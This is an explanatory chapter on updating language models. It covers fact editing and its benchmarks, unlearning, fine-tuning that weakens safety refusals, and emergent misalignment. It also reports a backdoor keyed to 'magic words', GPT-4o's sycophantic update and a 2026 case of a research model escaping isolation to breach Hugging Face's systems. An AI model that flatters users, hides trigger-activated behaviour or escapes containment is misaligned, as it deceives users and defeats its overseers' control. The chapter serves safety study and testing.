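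The edited key now gives $(0,1)$, as intended. The key $(0,1)$ has no overlap with the edited key, so it still gives $(0,1)$. But the key $(0.6,0.8)$ does overlap, so its value changes from $(0.6,0.8)$ to $(0,1.4)$. If that key belongs to another building in Seattle, the model may now be wrong about that building.

The matrix $C$ limits this damage for keys that come up often. Suppose the Wikipedia sample contained $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ once each and $(0.6,0.8)$ nine times. Multiplying each key by itself as a column and a row, and adding up the results, gives

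$$C = \begin{pmatrix}4.24&4.32\\4.32&6.76\end{pmatrix}$$

With this $C$, the same edit moves the value of $(0.6,0.8)$ only to about $(0.51,0.89)$, but it moves the value of $(0,1)$, which the simpler edit did not change, to about $(0.64,0.36)$. The formula limits the change to the common key's value by allowing a larger change to the rare key's value. Real keys contain thousands of numbers, so most pairs overlap much less than these do, but the overlap is rarely zero.

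### Four things to check after an edit

The usual tests of an edit cover four properties:

- Efficacy: the model gives the new answer to the statement used in the edit.
- Paraphrase, or generalization: it gives the new answer when someone words the question differently.
- Specificity, or locality: it gives its old answers about other subjects. After an edit to the sport Michael Jordan plays, it should not change Kobe Bryant's.
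- Ripple effects: it also changes other answers that depend on the edited fact.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, to test the first three. Its standard for efficacy is low, since an edit passes if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else. By this standard, both ROME and plain fine-tuning of one layer changed nearly every fact in GPT-2 XL, but fine-tuning did far more damage to neighboring facts. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model named a physician as Curie's collaborator and did not change the physicist Robert Millikan's field. Two rival methods also changed Millikan's field to medicine.

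ROME's success at editing facts is good evidence that its formula works, but only weak evidence about where the model stores them. Its edits worked best in the middle layers that causal tracing had identified, which seemed to confirm that facts are stored there. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing a fact to a layer did not help predict which layer was best to edit. An edit can work anywhere it can change the output, even if the model originally stored the fact elsewhere.

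### From one edit to thousands

ROME handles one fact at a time. To insert many together, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT, which solves for a single change that suits all the new facts and disturbs the old ones as little as possible:

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\mathsf T}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\mathsf T}\right)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, and the columns of $R$ are the gaps between wanted and current values. $C_0$ again summarizes the old keys, scaled by a number that sets how much they count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new key to give exactly the new value, while MEMIT minimizes the total squared error over old and new keys. In the two-number memory with $C_0$ as the identity matrix, MEMIT moves the value of $(1,0)$ only halfway, to $(0.5,0.5)$. A real memory has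 many directions that old keys hardly use, so MEMIT's compromise between old and new keys causes much less error there. MEMIT also divides the change among several layers (six in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights). Inserting 10,000 facts took 7.4 hours, or under three seconds each.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the compromise with a rule. Their program takes the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, finds the directions those keys do not use, and projects every change onto those directions with a matrix $P$. If the old keys are the columns of $K_0$, then

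$$(W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the old keys still give their old values. In the two-number memory, protecting $(0.6,0.8)$ leaves one free direction, $(0.8,-0.6)$. A change along it can still give $(1,0)$ its new value while $(0.6,0.8)$ stays exactly where it was. If the developer also wants to protect $(0,1)$, no free direction remains and the edit is impossible. Real keys rarely leave any direction completely unused, so AlphaEdit counts the ones they barely use as free.

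The table gives CounterFact scores as percentages, from three separate experiments:

| Experiment | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, single edits | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| | ROME, one by one | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| | MEMIT, all together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
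| Llama 3 8B, 2,000 edits in sequence | None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

Each score depends on which of two answers the model assigns a higher probability, so guessing would score 50. ROME's performance had begun to decline by the 32nd edit, and after 10,000 edits it had fallen to 50 on all three tests.

MEMIT did well when all the facts were edited at once, but real corrections arrive over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time and found that specificity fell continuously, though MEMIT lost only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME. The choice of model also matters. In Fang and colleagues' own tests, MEMIT still had 98.6% efficacy on GPT-J after 2,000 sequential edits. AlphaEdit did much better on Llama 3, but specificity still fell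 by more than 21 points. Its projection protects keys that resemble the Wikipedia sample but doesn't guarantee the same protection for other facts.

### Consequences that do not follow

Changing one fact normally changes others. If a country has a new prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the prime minister?" changes too. Zhong and colleagues built a test of such questions, *MQuAKE* (2023). Each answer depends on a chain of facts, at least one of which has been edited. Models that recalled the edited facts accurately did badly on these questions. A system that kept the new facts in a separate store, and looked them up at each step of the chain, did far better.

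*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested a wider range of consequences and likewise found that prominent editing methods often failed to produce consistent changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt got the best scores.

The formula helps explain why, since ROME changes the value that goes with one subject's key. The question "What landmarks are in Seattle?" uses the key for Seattle, and the equation doesn't change what that key returns. Even reversing the sentence takes a second edit, as Meng and colleagues acknowledged for both their methods. Invented facts also make the test somewhat unfair, because if the Space Needle were in Paris, it would be unclear which other facts about either city should change. True updates have a definite set of consequences, but an editing program can write them in only after they have been identified.

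### How the tests flattered the methods

Published scores were too high even on plain recall. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly, inserting each answer into a fresh copy of the model. Earlier tests had put success at about 96%, but the average was 38.5% when the edited models had to answer as they would for a user. Scores ranged from 1.2% for GRACE, which keeps edits in a separate module, to 58.5% for ROME and 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning, so the average understates the better methods.

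Much of the difference came from two features of the earlier editing tests. First, they supplied the correct earlier words at every step, whereas an ordinary test lets the model write its whole answer. When asked whom the photographer Grete Stern married (Horacio Coppola), a model that started with the wrong first name still got credit for producing "Coppola" after the tester had filled in "Horacio". Second, they cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. An edited model asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name, but the cutoff excluded the repetition from the score.

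When Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B questions without instructions and let it answer until it stopped by itself, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8%, and the fine-tuning method's fell from 100% to 20.2%. A prompt with ordinary task instructions made the model stop sooner, and both methods then scored a little over 50%. Many of the failed answers contain the right name and are wrong only in form, but users would still notice these failures.

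The researchers then made 1,000 edits in a row to each of three models. Models edited by fine-tuning answered an average of 40.5% of the edited questions correctly, compared with about 3% for the other methods. ROME, which had been among the best methods for single edits, scored about 0.1%.

### Half a million real changes

Most editing tests use invented or long-settled facts. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, instead compared successive copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024. They turned the additions and corrections into WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 questions with answers, in eight batches. They tested five open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, which on average got 82% of the questions wrong before any update.

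ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred edits. WISE, a method built for long streams of edits, lasted longer, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy had fallen back to that of the unedited model.

Retrieval did best by a wide margin. The software stored every question with its answer and placed the two closest matches in the context each time. The models then answered the original questions almost perfectly, but this was a very easy test because the store contained those exact questions. The scores on reworded questions are more useful. The models got 78.6% right when another model had reworded the questions, and 66.2% when that model had rewritten them in the voice of a character such as a pirate. These scores slipped for older batches as the store grew and the search returned more irrelevant entries. Answering took at most twice as long with retrieval.

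Retrieval also worked poorly for questions that combine two facts. For example, answering "Who makes the product that podcasts are named after?" requires knowing that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The question does not mention the iPod, so a search for similar questions easily misses the second fact. The software found both facts only 10% of the time, and even then the models had trouble combining them. A model that searches in several steps, as the *MQuAKE* system did, could look up the iPod first and then its maker, but Thede and colleagues tested a single search.

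Fine-tuning with a small LoRA adapter also beat the editing methods. The model learned roughly the first 100,000 changes well, but its accuracy then fell, eventually to its original level or below. Thede and colleagues prevented most of the decline by blending each newly trained adapter with the earlier one, giving the new one a weight of 0.25. This slowed learning at first but kept working through all eight batches. By the six-operations rule, even full fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights would take about two GPU-hours, or $8, for ten passes over the 6.9 million tokens in WikiBigEdit.

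### Fine-tuning catches up

Editing researchers had long dismissed fine-tuning as a weak competitor to their own methods, but in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Tang and colleagues found that editing studies had been fine-tuning badly. The studies trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next and never went back. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set of facts several times in small batches.

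The order of training alone made a large difference. Researchers taught Llama 3 8B a set of 1,000 facts in five groups of 200. When they finished training on each fact before starting the next, the model afterward answered correctly for 51% of the first group and 96% of the last. When they cycled through all the facts repeatedly, it answered correctly for at least 97% of every group. The same change raised overall success from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral-7B, another open model. Averaging each step over a batch of facts then reduced the damage to the model's general abilities.

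They also compared the effects of training different parts of the model. Training nearly any layer could teach it the 1,000 facts, which is further evidence against a single location for knowledge. Changing one matrix in a later layer usually did the least harm to other abilities, while fine-tuning all the weights did poorly. With these choices, the method handled 100,000 edits and models with up to 72 billion weights without loss of general ability, and its success rate was on average 33.7% higher than that of the best competing methods. For a stream of corrections, the researchers recommend replaying earlier edits by adding each new one to the accumulated set and fine-tuning on all of it again.

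Direct computation has improved too. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, made up to 2 million edits while keeping accuracy high. For each fact, the program runs the model once forward and once backward, and records the activation $h$ at the answer and the gradient there. It uses these to work out a target change for each fact, and then solves for one change to the matrix that suits the whole group:

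$$\Delta\theta = (H^{\mathsf T}H + I)^{-1}H^{\mathsf T}V$$

The rows of $H$ are the activations, and the rows of $V$ are the target changes. As edits accumulate, activations and gradients drift in size, which can make later changes too large. *UltraEdit* therefore rescales both activations and gradients using their average and spread over all edits so far. It ran more than seven times faster than the best earlier method. It could edit a model with 7 billion weights on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, whereas full fine-tuning with Adam would need about 112 gigabytes.

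Another approach leaves the original weights alone. In *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025) attach a single extra unit to the model and train a second network to generate that unit's weights for each question. A third network detects whether the question concerns an edited fact, and if it doesn't, the unit has no effect. The method outperformed competing methods at up to 10,000 edits, especially in leaving unrelated answers unchanged. But the new facts are stored in the second network and used only when the third detects a relevant question, so the system resembles retrieval more than a revised model.

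Old answers remain a problem when the same fact changes repeatedly. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the new answer without necessarily lowering that of the old one, which fits the earlier finding that models taught a new cure for a disease went on accepting the old cure. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, measure the gap between the two:

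$$m = \log P(\text{new answer}) - \log P(\text{old answer})$$

If the new answer has a probability of 0.6 and the old one 0.1, for example, $m$, the natural log of their ratio, is about 1.8. A later update brings the old answer back if it pushes $m$ below zero. The method therefore trains the model to give the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. It worked better than ordinary LoRA and MEMIT on reworded questions. When the researchers revised facts several times, however, the model still lost 27.5% of the unrelated knowledge they tested, compared with 46.1% for the closest competing method.

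Editing therefore no longer has to collapse after a few hundred changes, and developers can now write a very large number of separate answers into a model. But the headline results mostly measure whether the model correctly answers the original question or a reworded one, and a model can pass both tests without learning anything that follows from the new fact. Direct editing also did much worse than training on thousands of synthetic documents in the tests of deeper belief described earlier. Further training on varied examples is still the better-supported way to teach a fact that the model has to reason with.

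### Popular facts spread more errors

Most tests of specificity check a few facts that the researchers chose in advance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, looked for damage across a map of 432,562 verified facts about 100,015 people, places and things. The map links two facts if they share a person, place or thing. The researchers used LoRA to teach four models, with 2 to 31 billion weights, false claims such as that Lyon is the capital of France. The training data included several hundred ordinary questions with correct answers, to protect the models' other knowledge. The researchers then retested each model on facts up to five links from the false claims, using only facts it had previously gotten right.

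Errors appeared at every distance from the updated fact. The researchers tested about 139,000 pairs, each made up of an updated fact and a nearby one, and roughly 36% of the answers about the nearby facts went from right to wrong. They counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the expected name or a known alias, so some of these errors may only be changes in wording.

Zhang and colleagues called a fact popular if many other facts on the map pointed to the same answer. In all four models, popular facts that the model already knew were more likely to flip than obscure ones, even though models learn obscure facts less well. Updating a popular fact also tended to spread more errors, although this pattern was clear in only one model. Confusion between similar names explained little of this. The smallest of the four models was the most resistant to errors spreading.

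An update can do the most harm to the facts people ask about most, which is a problem for anyone correcting a model. Zhang and colleagues reduced the damage by holding the model to its original answers on a small set of popular facts during the update. This worked better than protecting facts chosen without regard to popularity. All four models learned by fine-tuning, so it is still unclear whether methods like ROME and *UltraEdit* produce the same pattern.

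### Removing knowledge

A developer can often correct an answer by putting the right one in the prompt, without changing the model. Developers may also want to remove knowledge, such as a person's private details, a copyrighted book, or information that would help someone make a weapon. They can instruct the model to avoid a subject, or they can block its answers with a filter, but the knowledge stays in the weights. If they have published the weights, anyone can run them without the instructions or the filter.

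Exact unlearning produces a model that could equally well have come from training without the unwanted data. The sure way to get one is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. For the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier cost example, each removal request would cost another $17.5 million.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to make this cheaper. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, or shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers. Deleting an example then means retraining only the model that saw it. With 20 shards, the $17.5 million falls to $875,000. The saving shrinks when requests arrive together. If $m$ requests fall at random on $S$ shards, the expected number of models to retrain is

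$$S\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^m\right]$$

With 20 requests and 20 shards, the developer would have to retrain about 13 of the 20 models, which avoids only about a third of the retraining. The larger obstacle for language models is that each of the 20 would learn from 750 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion, and the developer would have to run all 20 to answer one question. Sharding makes more sense for fine-tuning. If a company trains a separate adapter on each client's data, and the base model never saw that data, deleting a client's adapter removes all of that data's influence.

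Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and trains it to behave as if it had never seen the data. A simple version uses the loss

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{keep}} - \alpha L_{\text{forget}}$$

Here $L_{\text{keep}}$ is the usual loss on text the model should still handle well, $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the loss on the unwanted material, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to $L_{\text{forget}}$. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. Other versions train the model to give a harmless answer, or disrupt its activations, when the topic comes up. All of these methods take about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

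### Knowledge that comes back

The weakness of approximate unlearning is that its loss measures only what the model outputs. A model can therefore reduce its score on the unwanted material by no longer expressing the information, even if its weights still contain it.

Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They applied unlearning methods to a set of facts, briefly retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that could not be inferred from one another, so a model that recovered the untaught ones must still have had them in its weights. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, the retrained models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Unlearning looked more reliable on facts that researchers had added by fine-tuning, so tests that use such facts probably overstate how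 well it works.

Later studies had similar results. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that as few as 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the effects of leading unlearning methods. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested an ideal case, in which a model that had learned from unwanted data was trained to imitate one that had never seen it. The two models came to behave alike, but brief further training brought back the first model's old abilities much faster than a model new to them could have learned them.

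These results can be reconciled with how easily models forget things by accident, because tests of forgetting usually measure only whether the model still gives the right answer. In the twenty-fact experiment described earlier, facts the model could no longer use had often left traces in its probabilities. Training can easily make knowledge unusable for ordinary purposes while leaving enough for someone to recover it.

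### Leaving the data out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep unwanted knowledge out of models from the start by removing text that could help someone build a biological weapon from the pretraining data. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, then a trained classifier to check those more closely. Filtering increased the compute used by less than 1%, and the resulting models, with 6.9 billion weights, did as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered data.

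The researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens about the missing subject. The models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining. An attacker with enough new data can still teach any model a subject, but with these models the attacker had to supply the knowledge rather than revive it.

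Filtering has two limits that matter for updates. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in their context, so a model with access to a search engine also needs other safeguards. And the developer has to decide what to leave out before training begins, because fixing a problem discovered afterwards means retraining from scratch.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes a partial solution. After approximate unlearning, its method damages the model's weights with random noise, then trains the damaged model to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. Those outputs convey the wanted behavior but very little of the hidden knowledge. In experiments on small models, the method prevented recovery of that knowledge about as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computation. If that ratio held for the 70-billion-weight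 model, removing one subject thoroughly would cost $10.5 million to $14 million, about a million times the price of the $12 fine-tuning job.

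## Changing a model's behaviour, and testing it again

Developers also update models to change how they behave, for instance how friendly they sound or which requests they refuse. This usually takes far less data than teaching them facts. A pretrained model has learned from text by kind people, rude people and liars, so it can already produce almost any sort of reply. A few examples may be enough to make one sort of reply more likely.

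Limiting the change to the situations the developer intended is harder. Suppose a shop fine-tunes an assistant on 500 cheerful replies to questions about deliveries. The model could learn to be cheerful only about deliveries, or about everything, including a death in the customer's family. Both behaviours fit the examples equally well, so the training loss is the same for either. The shop can find out which one the model learned only by asking it about other subjects.

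### Harmless training that weakened refusals

The purpose of alignment training is to make a model behave as its developer intends, which includes refusing to help with crimes. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that later fine-tuning can undo some of this training even when the new data is harmless. They collected 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. They then fine-tuned two assistants with a single pass through popular public datasets, which teach a model to follow ordinary instructions or answer questions about images. The table gives the share of replies with the worst rating:

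| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (images) | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their alignment training, or that learning to be more helpful works against refusing. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Refusals of requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a developer who retested only one kind of request could easily miss the problem.

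Adding examples of refusals to the Alpaca data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers was 21.8% with 250 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, both still about four times the original rate. The refusals came from another research project, and the model only learned to imitate them. OpenAI had aligned the model by reinforcement learning from people's judgements, so a developer who could repeat that training would probably recover more of the original safety.

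Deliberate attacks did much more damage. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no harmful content that trained the model to act as an "absolutely obedient agent". Fine-tuning on these raised the rate from 0% to 87.3%, and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged the examples.

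Both models are now old, and a current model might respond differently. But the figures show why a company that fine-tunes an assistant, even for a harmless purpose, can't rely on safety tests done before the fine-tuning.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Training a model on one specific bad habit can worsen behavior that seems unrelated. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would wish for or what a bored user might do. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example by expressing hostile aims or giving harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

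*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on that work, notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. Flaws in the code therefore can't be the whole explanation. In the original examples, the assistant was also harming a user who trusted it, so the rule "harm the user without saying so" fits them as well as any narrower rule about code.

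Other researchers have since repeated the experiment, with mixed results for some models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on the insecure code and found that misaligned behavior rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and 13.4 points on a general test of alignment. It also cites studies that found a weak effect or none in Qwen3-32B. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that a larger Qwen3 model got worse, as did GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5. That paper trained the Qwen models through LoRA adapters, so the problem occurred even though the original weights did not change.

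Starting from a better-behaved model may not help either. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models that were better aligned at the start tended to worsen more, with a correlation of −0.60. Initial alignment therefore accounts for 36% of the variation in how much the models worsened, and the correlation may only mean that some models change more than others under any fine-tuning.

Adjusting the training schedule has not solved the problem so far. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several schedules and found no run that learned the narrow task equally well while staying clearly better aligned elsewhere. They also used the activations that each test question produced in the original model to predict, with some success, how badly the fine-tuned model would answer that question. A method like this might one day help testers decide what to test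 first.

### When the repair hides the damage

Emergent misalignment looked easy to repair at first. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that further training on a small number of correct answers suppressed it, even when those answers came from a different field than the bad ones. The paper warns that this may not work for other kinds of misalignment. It also reports that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after only 5 to 10 training steps on harmless human-written text.

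*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested the repair more thoroughly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model's rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions fell almost to zero, but it was ten times higher, at 0.41%, when a system prompt about coding preceded the same questions. The later training had mostly changed the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations, and some of the bad behaviour remained in a setting like the one where the model had learned it.

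Someone could hide a behavior this way on purpose. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 examples of refusals and 100 harmful examples that each included three "magic words". The model then gave the worst kind of reply to 4.2% of their test requests without the magic words, and to 63.3% of the same requests with them.

### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general reason why alignment is so easy to disturb. Developers pretrain a model on vastly more text than they use to align it, and Ji and colleagues argue that further training disturbs the lessons of the smaller dataset far more. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one:

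$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

Here $|D_1|$ and $|D_2|$ are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets, and each $\Delta$ is how much worse the model's predictions fit that dataset after new training, measured by KL divergence. If a developer pretrained a model on 15 trillion tokens and aligned it on 1.5 billion, its fit to the alignment data would worsen 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

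Ji and colleagues first tested whether a model moves back toward its earlier behavior more easily than it moves forward. They saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones. The loss was lower when training on earlier answers in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A later checkpoint has also passed through the earlier one's state, which could make the return easier regardless of what the model learned in pretraining.

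Their second experiment is more useful to someone revising a model. They trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster before leveling off. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

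The formula assumes, among other simplifications, that the model learns from all the data together, whereas developers train in stages. The experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights and much simpler alignment training than a commercial assistant gets. They support the direction of the slide better than its predicted size. The direction also agrees with the results of Padmanabhan and colleagues described earlier, in which training assistants on news passages did the most damage to the abilities that post-training had improved most. Extra alignment training before an update is therefore a poor substitute for repeating some of it during or after the update.

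### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company made the update. OpenAI calls its regular revisions of ChatGPT's models "mainline updates", and it had released five major ones for GPT-4o in the year since launch. Each update involves new post-training. Staff often test many small adjustments to the training separately, then combine them into one model.

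During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, popular with users, and in line with OpenAI's published rules for its models. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

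An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one. A new signal scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher, and it counts for 0.4 as much as the main signal. The honest answer still wins, by 0.08. But if a second change favors flattery equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.04:

$$0.2-0.4\times0.3=0.08 \qquad 0.2-2\times0.4\times0.3=-0.04$$

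Testing each change separately would find nothing wrong, but during reinforcement learning, even a small difference in the combined score can change the model's behaviour in a very large number of conversations.

### Why the tests passed it

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality gave generally good results.
- Safety tests that could block a release looked mostly for harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy.
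- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length, and some said that its behavior felt slightly off.

The A/B test was a particularly weak check here because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. A more flattering model could therefore do well on the test, even though the flattery was the problem. OpenAI released the update despite the experts' doubts, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

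The reversal took longer than the release:

- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished on Friday.
- Sunday, April 27: after watching early use for two days, it changed the system prompt late at night to reduce the flattery.
- Monday, April 28: it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces both versions of the prompt. The old one included the words "Try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem. The new prompt was a stopgap until the company could replace the weights.

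OpenAI could replace them because it still had the earlier checkpoint, so it didn't need to train the flattery out of the new model first. Any developer who keeps old checkpoints can do the same. Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said that problems of personality, reliability and deception could now block a release, even when numerical results look good.

### Testing every new checkpoint

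Because weights are shared, a new checkpoint can behave differently from the last one on any input. A developer therefore has to repeat the tests of what the model can do and what it refuses, along with regression tests, which check that what used to work still does. An average score can't replace these tests because gains on some questions can hide losses on others, as happened with the six open models updated with recent web pages.

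Rare behavior takes many tests to find. If a model misbehaves in a fraction $p$ of its answers, the chance of seeing no bad answer in $n$ independent attempts is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The standard test for emergent misalignment has eight questions, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* collected 30 answers to each, or 240 in all. *Conditional misalignment* found bad answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt. At that rate, a test of 240 answers would find no bad ones 37% of the time. A tester would need about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. Without the coding prompt, the rate is a tenth as high, so the tester would need about 7,300.

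Producing 7,300 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $73 at the price used earlier for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Doing this with separate questions for each combination of 100 behaviors and ten system prompts would cost $73,000, about 6,000 times as much as the $12 fine-tuning job. Tests in which a model works as an agent for hours cost even more. Extra answers don't help if the testers don't think of the right behavior or prompt, as with sycophancy in April 2025.

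Frontier developers' safety policies generally specify when the developers will run such tests, such as during training and before and after release, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and so wants tests it can run more frequently. Automated tests can keep up with that pace more easily than the expert testers who sensed a problem with GPT-4o. Releasing a new version every five hours, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor has done, leaves expert testers almost no time.

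### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI now requires reviews at several points before the public gets a model. It tightened its requirements after an incident in July 2026, when a research model escaped from its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides the process into three stages. A Japanese news account of the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes them:

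- Research: OpenAI trains and tests the model without internet access. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet count on the model's alignment.
- Internal deployment: employees use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily staff can monitor it. Some tests replay records of past work by Codex, its coding agent, to see how the new model tends to act.
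- External deployment: the public gets access after further safety tests and automated attacks. The most capable models also go to outside testers, and OpenAI looks again at the alarms that monitoring raised during internal use.

The model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under that rule, developers would have to do some of the work of showing that a model is safe before they have a finished model to test.

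Internal deployment also helps with untested situations, because employees will ask for things that nobody thought to test. It would probably have exposed some of GPT-4o's flattery, though the experts who noticed something in 2025 did not persuade the company to wait.

### Why customers pin versions

An AI company's customers each face a smaller version of the same job. A business usually writes its prompts by trial and error against one model, so the prompts come to depend on that model's habits. Suppose an older model gave overly long answers, so the business told it three times to be brief. A newer model that follows instructions more closely might answer in a single word. A program that expects only a number may also fail if the new model adds a polite sentence, even though a person would find the reply good.

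Many businesses therefore pin a version by having their software request a model by its exact name, such as GPT-4o-2024-08-06, even after newer ones are released. They can then test a successor at their own pace and switch when it passes. ChatGPT users could not do this in April 2025, when the model behind their conversations changed within two days.

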